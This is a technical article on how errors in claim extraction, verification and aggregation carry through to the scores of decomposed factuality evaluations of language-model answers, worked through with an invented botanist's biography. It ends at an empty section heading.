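# Error propagation in evaluations that split a text into claims, check each claim and combine the results

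## How a decomposed evaluation turns a text into a score

In a decomposed evaluation, a language model breaks a text into short statements, called claims, that a reader could check one at a time. A second model, the verifier, compares each claim with evidence, and a rule combines the verdicts into a score, a pass or fail, or an alarm. Researchers use the method mostly on long answers written by language models, such as biographies or medical advice. The usual alternative is a holistic judge, a language model that reads the whole text and gives one verdict without listing claims first. Each step of a decomposed evaluation can go wrong, and an error in an early step, such as a missed claim, carries through to the final result. This is called error propagation.

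The main reason to split long answers into claims is that they are seldom all true or all false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A verdict that requires full support discards most of that detail, because it gives zero both to a biography with two thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. Adding a middle label such as "partly supported" is of limited help, because annotators disagree about where it applies. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives another reason for splitting. It argues that when a judge assesses a response as one unit, the correct content around an isolated error hides the error. This depends on how well the judge reads, so it may not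 hold for every judge.

### One biography through five steps

Take an invented botanist, and suppose that a language model wrote this about her:

> Ilse Maren was a Danish botanist, born in Aarhus in 1904. She studied in Uppsala and joined the Botanical Garden in Copenhagen in 1931. Her first book, a guide to coastal mosses, appeared in 1938. It won the Holm Prize. She died in 1979.

Extraction turns the text into a list of claims (many papers call this step decomposition). Decontextualisation then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without its neighbours. After both steps the list might read:

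1. Ilse Maren was Danish.
2. Ilse Maren was a botanist.
3. Ilse Maren was born in Aarhus.
4. Ilse Maren was born in 1904.
5. Ilse Maren studied in Uppsala.
6. Ilse Maren joined the Botanical Garden in Copenhagen in 1931.
7. Ilse Maren's first book was a guide to coastal mosses.
8. Ilse Maren's first book appeared in 1938.
9. Ilse Maren's first book won the Holm Prize.
10. Ilse Maren died in 1979.

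Another extractor could reasonably split claim 6 or merge claims 3 and 4. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives an example from a paragraph about a Russian fighter aircraft. One extraction method produced eight claims, some as vague as "one factor is its performance in combat situations". Another produced five and left out the paragraph's last sentence.

Claim 9 shows why decontextualisation is needed. A verifier can't check "It won the Holm Prize" without knowing what "it" refers to. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a real example of the same problem, a claim that names the director of "the film" without saying which film.

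Retrieval fetches evidence for each claim from an encyclopedia or a web search. Suppose it finds a complete and accurate encyclopedia entry on Maren, which gives 1906 as her year of birth and records the Holm Prize for her second book. In the verification step, the verifier compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. Min and colleagues define this label by whether a chosen source supports the fact, leaving aside whether the fact is true everywhere. A true claim that the source omits is therefore labeled unsupported. Because Maren's entry is complete and accurate, the supported claims here are exactly the true ones. Claims 4 and 9 are labeled unsupported, and the other eight are labeled supported.

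Aggregation is the last step. The simplest rule divides the supported claims by all the claims, which gives 8/10, or 0.8.

This answer is the running example from here on. It has ten claims, eight true and two false, so its score is 0.8 when every step works. A dropped claim or a wrong label will change that score.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most later systems descend from three methods that share this outline and differ in the details.

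FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a response into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote these facts, working through the response one sentence at a time. The evidence is the subject's Wikipedia page, from which the automatic version retrieves five passages per fact. A response's score is the share of its facts that the page supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it did not decline to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open re-implementation, restates the three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, the source does not contradict itself, and all facts weigh the same, so Maren's nationality counts as much as her prize.

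The automatic version doesn't discard any facts. Human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt and skip checking it, but these facts seem to have stayed in the denominator. For ChatGPT, the published shares are 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% lost to declined prompts. The published score of 58.3 is 50.0 as a percentage of 85.8, the sum of the first three shares.

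How well did the automatic score match the human one? The 2023 abstract gives an error below 2%, which here means the gap in percentage points between the two scores for a whole system. The human scores were 42.5 for InstructGPT, 58.3 for ChatGPT and 71.5 for PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine attached. Min and colleagues tried several verifiers:

| Verifier (all with retrieval) | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
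|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Small LLaMA model | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Small LLaMA model plus a word-probability check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |

No single verifier stays within two points of the human scores for every system. The headline figure uses the best verifier for each system, which an evaluator could not pick in advance for a new model. A verifier can also come close to the human total while judging individual facts poorly. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT as verifier was better at finding the unsupported facts than LLaMA with the extra check (an F1 score of 80.2 against 70.5), yet its total was further off. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting facts that the annotators had rejected, while LLaMA's mistakes in the two directions largely cancelled out.

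These results are for models from 2022 and 2023. Zhao and colleagues later checked both methods on 786 facts from the same biography task, using three annotators who could search the whole internet. FActScore's labels agreed with the majority of annotators on 70% of the facts, and SAFE's on 84%. Much of FActScore's shortfall comes from using a single page as evidence. For example, the Wikipedia page of the actor Lanny Flaherty does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejects a correct statement about who directed it.

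SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published by Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of a single page. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how SAFE takes over FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. One model call per claim replaces vague references with names, and another decides whether the claim is relevant enough to the question to be worth checking. For each remaining claim, a model writes a search query and reads the results, by default five times, and then assigns a label. The relevance step is meant to discard irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues object that it discards relevant ones too. SAFE is also slow. Zhao and colleagues measured 28 minutes and about half a dollar per response when the calls ran one after another.

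VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, discards material earlier, during extraction. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail, such as time and place, to identify it. This excludes opinions, advice and fiction. If the biography had gone on to compare Maren's prose to a beach at low tide, FActScore would have extracted the comparison, found no support for it and lowered the score to 8/11, while VeriScore would have ignored it. The difference has little effect on biographies but matters a great deal for other kinds of text. VeriScore's extractor found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories.

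VeriScore also decontextualises claims as it extracts them. The extractor works on one sentence at a time but receives the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence as context, so it can fill in names. Each claim then serves as a Google search query, and the verifier reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. Song and colleagues first used separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims, but merged them into "unsupported" after human annotators found only 9 contradicted claims among 320. An unsupported claim in VeriScore is therefore usually one for which the search results were inconclusive, rather than one shown to be false.

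Researchers still use the method with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Some successors merge the steps to save time. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore trains one small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

FActScore's ratio is factual precision. In the notation of Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, T is the number of extracted claims and S the number of supported ones, so

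precision = S/T.

Precision has an obvious loophole. A model that writes two safe sentences and stops can score 1.0. SAFE and VeriScore close it by adding a form of recall:

recall = min(1, S/K),

where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it is zero when S is zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot make up for very low recall with perfect precision.

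The table sets the running example beside a terse answer and one twice as long.

| Answer | S | T | Precision | Recall, K = 8 | F1@8 | Recall, K = 16 | F1@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Running example | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Twice as long | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The running example ties with the longer answer when K is 8 but scores well below it when K is 16, even though its text is the same. For each kind of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced, which gave values from 11 to 32. Other choices are possible, and researchers disagree about them.

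The name "recall" overstates what this quantity measures, which is how much supported material an answer contains, up to a quota, regardless of which material it is. Min and colleagues include a biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts right but omits how she came to the throne. Such an answer would earn full recall if it contained enough other correct facts.

### Rubrics as lists written in advance

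A rubric addresses that last problem by setting the list before anyone sees the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria and calls it atomic when each criterion is a yes-or-no question. A judge (again a language model) marks each criterion as met or not met, and a rule adds up the marks. A rubric for Maren's biography might require the answer to give 1906 as her year of birth and to mention her work on mosses. The running example would meet only the second criterion.

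The design is the same, except that a person has usually done the extraction beforehand, and the judge takes each criterion and looks for it in the answer. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* of Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), experts split each reference answer into yes-or-no assertions, about 45 per question in the harder half of the test, and three judge models vote on whether the response contains each one. The judges never see the source documents, because the experts have already checked the assertions against them. The denominator no longer depends on what the answer contains, so an omission lowers the score. Shaik and colleagues found that even experts needed several rounds of revision to remove duplicate, compound and ambiguous assertions from their lists.

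Criteria can also carry weights. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, gives each physician-written criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or wrong content. According to the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive points available. If the criteria are worth 5, 3, 2 and −4 points, and an answer meets all but the second, it scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.3. Some evaluations use many criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), for example, graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews against 41,180 criteria, with a separate model request for each.

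The final score also depends on whether negative scores are raised to zero before or after averaging. The pseudocode raises each answer's negative score to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows the official protocol, averaging first and clipping only the mean. Two answers scoring −0.4 and 0.8 get a combined score of 0.4 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

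### Ratio, verdict or alarm

A ratio suits grading, where the aim is to compare models and partial credit carries information. Other uses need a decision.

The strictest decision rule passes a text only if every item passes, and the running example fails it. Among the medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* (2026) reports, PhysicianBench uses this rule, counting a case as solved only when all its checkpoints pass, while HealthBench Professional gives partial credit. Hu and colleagues use a softer rule. Their verifier gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the text counts as supported if the harmonic mean of the scores exceeds 0.5. If the verifier gave 0.9 to each of the eight true claims about Maren and 0.1 to each of the two false ones, the ordinary average would be 0.74 and the harmonic mean about 0.35. With the same threshold of 0.5, the text would therefore pass if the scores were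 combined by the ordinary average but fail under the harmonic mean.

A monitoring system checks outputs as a model produces them and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a guideline supports three of the four claims in a clinical answer. The ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold of 0.85, so the system sends the answer to a human reviewer. The running example scores 0.8, so it would also be sent for review. Raising the threshold catches more bad answers but also sends the reviewer more good ones, so evaluators judge a monitor by two numbers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the miss rate, which is the share of bad cases that raise no alarm, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that raise one.

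A ratio is an awkward trigger for an alarm because true claims dilute false ones. If Maren's two errors were in an answer with forty claims, the ratio would rise to 0.95, well above the threshold, and the alarm would not go off. An alarm that goes off at any unsupported claim avoids this problem, but a single wrong verdict on a true claim can set it off, and the verifier has many chances to make that mistake in a forty-claim answer.

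## What the arithmetic says about errors passing from step to step

The simplest model of error propagation treats an evaluation as a chain of k steps, each with the same probability p of going wrong. If the steps fail independently, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a hospital discharge summary that three GPT-4 judges check in turn for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If each judge is right 85% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. With five judges it would be about 56%.

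Li and colleagues assume the 85% based on correlations between judges and experts in the studies they reviewed, but a correlation is not the share of verdicts that are right. They present the result as an illustration, and none of the 49 healthcare studies in their review had measured how errors build up across steps.

The 39% is also the chance of an error somewhere in the chain. It equals the chance of a wrong final result only if errors are independent, no later step corrects an earlier error, and every error makes the final result wrong. The last condition is doubtful even here, since a misjudged clarity score doesn't make the medication verdict wrong. It doesn't hold for a ratio like the one in the Maren biography, where each claim has its own chain of extraction, decontextualisation, retrieval and verification. If each of those four steps works 95% of the time, a claim gets through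 all four without error with probability 0.81, so about two of the ten claims have an error. Each of those two claims changes the score by about a tenth at most, and they may change it in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues propose limiting this compound error to 30% for low clinical risk, 10% for moderate risk and 5% for high risk, and advise against chains of more than three steps. By their formula, a three-step chain stays below 5% only if each judge errs less than 1.7% of the time.

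### Steps that fail on the same inputs

Rayner, Carter and colleagues found evidence in 1994 that errors at different steps are not independent. Their paper, *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, tested a system that translated spoken English about air travel into Swedish. Its speech recogniser failed on 212 of 1,001 utterances. The researchers replaced those 212 with correct transcripts and ran the next step, grammatical analysis, on them. It failed on 36% of them, against 10.5% of the utterances that the recogniser had got right. An utterance that failed recognition was therefore about 3.5 times as likely to fail analysis, even with a correct transcript. For the next two steps, the ratios were 3.4 and 2.1.

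Multiplying the four steps' separate success rates predicts that 46.5% of utterances will be translated well, but 53.8% were. The same difficult utterances caused errors at several steps, so the failures overlapped and fewer utterances failed in total than predicted. Length doesn't explain the overlap, because the gap was slightly wider among utterances of ten words or fewer. Rayner and colleagues thought it more likely that all the components had been tuned to similar sentences, so unusual sentences were hard for all of them.

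The ratio of 3.5 comes from a system with hand-built grammars and doesn't apply to current models, but the mechanism plausibly does, because a sentence full of unclear pronouns is hard both to split into claims and to check.

Multiplication itself is not the problem. If an evaluator measures each step only on the inputs that survived the earlier steps, the product is exact:

789/1001 × 706/789 × 653/706 × 539/653 = 539/1001.

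Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use conditional rates of this kind to bound the reliability of multi-step reasoning, so they don't need to assume independence. In practice, however, people usually test components separately, and a verifier's accuracy on clean, hand-written claims is not the conditional rate needed for the calculation.

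The correlation term in Li and colleagues' formula lowers the compound error, although they write that correlation increases it. At the correlation of 0.6 that they assume for judges from one model family, the compound error falls from 39% to about 19%. A decrease is correct, because a chain fails when any one judge errs, and correlated errors overlap, as Rayner and colleagues found. Correlation does increase error when three judges vote on the same question and the majority wins, because the vote is wrong only if at least two judges err together. If each judge errs independently with probability p = 15%, the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 6.1% (Li and colleagues print 5.7%, which omits the last term). At a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 11.4%.

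The product can also be too optimistic. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, points out that handing results from one worker to another introduces new failures, which make overall accuracy lower than the product. With the model, the stages, their prompts and the completion budget held fixed, *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40.5 accuracy points at the interfaces between stages, losses that no test of a single stage would reveal.

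### Errors that later steps repair

Suppose that a check notices a failed step and triggers a retry. Santos writes the step's accuracy after repair as

p + (1 − p)q,

where p is now the chance that the step is right first time and q is the chance that the system both detects and fixes a failure. With p = 0.85 and q = 0.5, each step's accuracy rises to 0.925, and the chance of an error in three steps drops from 39% to 21%.

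This helps only with errors that the check can detect. Santos ran language-model agents on 40 invented tax cases and injected faults. The system tolerated timeouts and tool failures, but a single false record in the correct format lowered accuracy in every configuration. Accuracy fell most in the configurations that divided the work most finely. In a decomposed evaluation, a fluent claim that misstates the original text is equivalent to such a record.

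Retrying has another limit. Liu and colleagues analyse a system that repeats each step until a result passes a check. In one of their examples there are 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, the system gives up after twelve tries, and 0.02% of the accepted results are wrong. The whole chain then comes out right with a probability of at least

[(1 − 0.5¹²)(1 − 0.0002)]^100 ≈ 0.956.

More tries make the system less likely to get stuck, but they do not change the 0.02%. The bound is tight when nothing can undo an error after the check accepts it, but a system that repairs old errors can do better.

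Pipelines can recover from some errors without any check. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tested pipelines that solve arithmetic problems by introducing one deliberate fault in the first stage. Each later stage saw only the output of the stage before it, yet four open models kept between 23% and 67% of their fault-free accuracy. The damage was still heavy, but assuming that every error is fatal is too pessimistic even for a pipeline this strict.

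The exponent k may also be too large. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) criticises the claim that long outputs from language models must go wrong because every token (a word or piece of a word) adds an independent risk. It cites measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context. If most steps carry almost no risk, k should count only the others.

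### Wrong verdicts in a ratio

The chain rule gives the chance that something goes wrong, but not how far a score moves or in which direction. For that, start with the verifier and assume that extraction is perfect. Let θ be the share of claims that are true. The verifier accepts a fraction q1 of the true claims (its sensitivity) and rejects a fraction q0 of the false ones (its specificity), so it wrongly accepts the remaining 1 − q0. Adding the true claims it accepts to the false claims it accepts gives the expected observed ratio:

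p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for judges of whole responses, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 as an example. The same algebra applies to judges of individual claims.

| True share θ | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Observed ratio p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
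| 0.80 (Maren) | 0.720 | 0.060 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.87 |

The same verifier scores a poor text too high, because there are many false claims it can wrongly accept, and a good text too low, because there are many true claims it can wrongly reject. It scores a text of middling quality exactly right. At θ = 0.95, nearly three quarters of the claims it rejects are true, and this share rises as false claims become rarer.

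At θ = 0.75 the verifier still mislabels 15% of the claims, but half of those errors raise the score and half lower it, so they cancel out. Min and colleagues saw the same cancellation with one of their verifiers.

The score rises linearly with the true share θ, with slope q1 + q0 − 1, which is 0.6 here. Systems with true shares of 0.50 and 0.95 score 0.60 and 0.87, so a gap of 45 points shrinks to 27. The better system still scores higher if the verifier has the same error rates on both. But the verifier might accept claims more readily from a second system that writes in a plainer style, with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.6. If 75% of that system's claims are true, it scores 0.81, above the 0.78 of a first system whose claims are 80% true. An evaluator who knows q1 and q0 can correct a score by solving the formula for θ, but in this case would need separate error rates for each system.

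### When every claim must pass

The same verifier gives very different results under a strict rule that passes an answer only if the verifier accepts every claim. A fully true answer with ten claims gets a ratio of 0.9 on average, but it passes the strict rule with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. With forty claims, the probability is 1.5%. The verifier would need a sensitivity of 99% for a fully true ten-claim answer to pass nine times in ten.

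A pass is still evidence that an answer is good. The Maren biography, which has two false claims, would pass only if the verifier accepted all eight true claims and missed both errors. The probability of that is 0.9^8 × 0.3², or about 4%. The strict rule is good at stopping bad answers, but it also rejects most good ones.

These figures assume independent errors. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) works through the same 0.9^10 and warns that the true chance can fall below 35% when errors cluster. That can happen if one early mistake also lowers the average accuracy. If the average stays at 90% and the errors are concentrated in some answers, the chance rises. For example, a verifier might accept every true claim in half of the answers and 80% of them in the other half. Its average sensitivity is still 0.9, but a fully true ten-claim answer passes with probability (1 + 0.8^10)/2, or 55%.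 The expected ratio is 0.9, the same as with independent errors.

### Missed, repeated and altered claims

Hu and colleagues sort the extraction errors they found into omissions, ambiguity, over-decomposition (needless splitting and repetition) and changes of meaning. Several of these change the Maren biography's score even when the verifier judges every claim correctly. F1@16 is the combined measure from the earlier table, with 16 supported claims counted as full recall.

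| What extraction does | S/T | Precision | F1@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 8/10 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Drops both false claims | 8/8 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Drops two true claims | 6/8 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Drops four true claims and one false | 4/5 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Splits each true claim in two | 16/18 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Splits each false claim in two | 8/12 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Merges birthplace and birth year | 7/9 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
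| Alters the prize claim so that it is true | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The alteration is easy to make. If decontextualisation turns "It won the Holm Prize" into "A book by Ilse Maren won the Holm Prize", the claim becomes true, because her second book did win it. The verifier then correctly accepts a statement that is not in the biography.

A short formula covers the drops and splits. If each true claim produces a items in the list on average, and each false claim produces b, precision becomes

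aθ / (aθ + b(1 − θ)).

The values of a and b affect precision only through their ratio. An extractor that loses half of the true claims and half of the false ones leaves precision unchanged, while one that loses mainly false claims can raise it to 1.0, so an extractor's overall miss rate does not show how far off the precision is. Losses of every kind affect F1@K, because recall depends on the number of supported claims. However, splitting claims easily inflates F1@K. In the table, cutting each true claim in two raises F1@16 from 0.62 to 0.94 without adding any information to the biography.

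Real extractors do sometimes extract the same fact more than once. In an example from *TriQua* (2026), a sentence said that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two competitions, and the extractor produced four units for these three facts. If the repeated fact were true and one of the others false, precision would be 3/4 when it should be 2/3. If the repeated fact were the only false one, precision would be 2/4. Merging the repeats changed TriQua's results by only a few thousandths, so accidental repetition may matter little on average. Deliberate repetition can have a larger effect. *Core* (2024) found that the precision metrics then in use often gave high scores to repetitive or obvious text. Ten extra statements that Maren was a botanist would raise her biography's score from 8/10 to 18/20.

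If extraction returns no claims, the ratio becomes 0/0 and the evaluator has to choose a value. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) describes a method that filters claims and then requires all the remaining ones to be supported. A response with no claims left passes by convention under that method but scores zero under F1@K.

A noisy verifier reduces the effect of extraction errors on the score, so extraction and verification errors don't simply add up. Splitting both false claims lowers the Maren score by 13 points when the verifier is perfect. With Lee and colleagues' verifier, it lowers the score by only 8 points, from 0.78 to 0.70, because the slope of 0.6 shrinks every difference that reaches the verifier.

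### Missing and misread verdicts

A language model that receives ten claims in one request sometimes returns only nine verdicts. Even if all nine are correct, the score depends on which claim is missing a verdict and how the code handles the omission.

| Treatment of the missing verdict | It belonged to a true claim | It belonged to a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim out | 7/9 = 0.78 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
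| Count it as unsupported | 7/10 = 0.70 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Count it as supported | 8/10 = 0.80 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

One missing verdict can therefore put the score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. Researchers treat missing verdicts differently, sometimes within one paper. When an output never arrives, Santos marks it as missing in results for single steps but counts it as wrong in results for whole cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study of panels of judges, Kohli (2026) replaces unreadable verdicts with random labels. This is harmless there because fewer than 0.1% of the verdicts were unreadable.

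If code matches verdicts to claims by position, a missing verdict on claim 2 also moves every later verdict up one place. The score is still 7/9, but the evaluation now marks Maren's birthplace and the date of her first book as wrong, though both are right, and accepts the wrong birth year and the wrong prize.

The code can also misread a verdict it receives. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that looked for the word CORRECT in each verdict. Since INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program read every negative verdict as positive and reported 100% accuracy for a small model on a trivia test. The researchers noticed because they had read some of the wrong answers. "Unsupported" also contains "supported", so a program that looked for "supported" would give the Maren biography 10/10.

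### Averages, minimums and the rules between them

Many verifiers score each claim between 0 and 1, which makes combining the results more complicated. Suppose an answer has ten claims, nine scored 0.95 and one scored very low, and it passes if the combined score exceeds 0.5.

| Rule | Weak claim at 0.05 | Weak claim at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.86, pass | 0.87, pass |
| Geometric mean | 0.71, pass | 0.76, pass |
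| Harmonic mean | 0.34, fail | 0.51, pass |
| Minimum | 0.05, fail | 0.10, fail |

The weak claim barely affects the arithmetic mean but completely determines the minimum. Hu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because a single verifier error can decide the minimum, but their rule only reduces that problem. Scores of 0.05 and 0.10 both mean that the verifier almost certainly rejects the claim. Rewording the prompt could produce a difference that small, yet the difference reverses the verdict on the whole answer.

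The harmonic mean becomes more lenient as answers get longer. If the pass mark is 0.5 and all the other claims score 0.95, the weakest claim needs a score of about 0.17 for a five-claim answer to pass, 0.095 for ten claims, 0.05 for twenty and 0.026 for forty. A long answer can therefore pass with a claim that would make a short one fail, much as it can with false claims under a plain ratio. Taking the minimum score instead becomes stricter as answers get longer.

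*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* combines claim scores with a geometric mean, but sets the combined score to zero if the evidence against any claim outweighs the evidence for it, giving that claim a score of zero or less. In the ten-claim example, a weak claim at 0.01 gives a combined score of 0.60, and one at −0.01 gives 0. The jump is intentional, so that well-supported claims can't offset a contradicted one. But it also makes the combined score most sensitive to verifier error when a claim's score is near zero, where a tiny error can change the result from 0.60 to 0.

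A metric's stated definition sometimes differs from its formula. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for a metric in an evaluation toolkit, calls a response faithful if the retrieved text supports all its claims, but scores the response by the fraction of its claims that are supported. The Maren biography therefore scores 0.8 even though it is unfaithful by the page's definition.

An evaluator must also choose how to combine many answers into one score for a model. *DisasterVLG* (2026), which evaluates descriptions of disaster images, averages the scores of the responses for its main results and pools all the claims for a separate breakdown. Pooling gives long responses more weight. If the Maren biography has 8 of 10 claims supported and another answer has 20 of 40, the average score is 0.65 and the pooled score is 28/50, or 0.56.

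### The effective number of claims

How much reliability a score gains from using forty claims instead of ten depends on whether the verifier's errors are independent. For example, if retrieval fetches the page of a different person named Ilse Maren, that one mistake may cause ten wrong verdicts.

Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors on two claims from the same answer. Averaging over T claims then gives an error rate whose variance is 1 + (T − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. The answer is worth only as many independent claims as would produce that variance:

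effective number = T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | 10 claims | 40 claims | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

As the number of claims T grows, the effective number of independent claims approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, going from ten claims to forty adds about as much information as one more independent claim would.

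The formula comes from survey statistics, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts by the same author and calls the factor 1 + (T − 1)ρ the design effect. The width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect. If a benchmark has 100 answers with ten claims each, and verdicts within an answer correlate at 0.2, the 1,000 claims carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent should be 1.67 times as wide.

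Studies have measured how strongly errors correlate among judges who assess the same item. Kohli had nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind would raise that number to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten judges comparing pairs of answers, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

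Both results concern several judges assessing the same question, and one verifier's errors across several claims could be more or less correlated than those judges' errors. The results do show that adding a second or third model to check each claim helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

An answer's effective number also depends on which statistic is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows of grouped data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile, because extreme values clustered less than moderate ones. An evaluator who calculates the effective number for an average score therefore can't reuse it to set an alarm threshold.

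## Fact-checking experiments: whole texts against separate claims

Splitting a text is worthwhile only if verifiers judge short claims better than long texts by enough to make up for the extra errors that splitting introduces. Calculating how errors combine can't settle this, so researchers test it by giving a verifier the same text twice, once whole and once as separate claims. They compare both verdicts with a gold label, a human-made label that the experiment treats as correct. The first such experiments had conflicting results.

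Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, found that splitting helped. They collected Wikipedia sentences and the web articles they cite, used GPT-3.5 to split each sentence into three claims on average, and combined the claims' scores with a harmonic mean. Their verifiers were T5 models, which are small by current standards. Splitting raised one verifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random supported sentence higher than a random unsupported one, from 82.0% to 88.0%. AUROC doesn't require a pass mark, and results were less consistent on measures that do. A second T5 model, trained on other data, improved in AUROC from 80.2% to 83.2% after splitting, but its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 71.5%.

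Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, found no consistent benefit from splitting. They used the same splitting prompt on a collection of ten datasets, and passed a sentence only if the verifier accepted every claim in it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects, so guessing scores 50. Splitting moved GPT-4's average score from 75.3 to 75.6 and raised the cost of running it from $107 to $212. Of seven smaller verifiers, four gained slightly and three lost up to 3.3 points. Although GPT-4's average barely changed, its score fell from 80.4 to 77.6 on WiCE and rose from 67.6 to 73.2 on answers from search engines.

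The third result came from *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of ChatGPT's answers. The paper reported that evaluators working on separate claims were the most effective. But Hu and colleagues point out that splitting sentence-sized segments into claims made ChatGPT a more accurate verifier and GPT-4 a less accurate one.

These experiments use different verifiers, aggregation rules and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. WiCE also shows how claims can be easier to check without making the final verdict better. With the right evidence in the prompt, GPT-4 judged 92% of single claims correctly but only 77% of whole sentences, on 100 examples of each. A sentence contains about three claims. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the verdict wrong, checking the claims separately would give the right verdict for about 78% of sentences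 (0.92³), which is almost no better than checking each sentence whole.

### Three verifiers on four datasets

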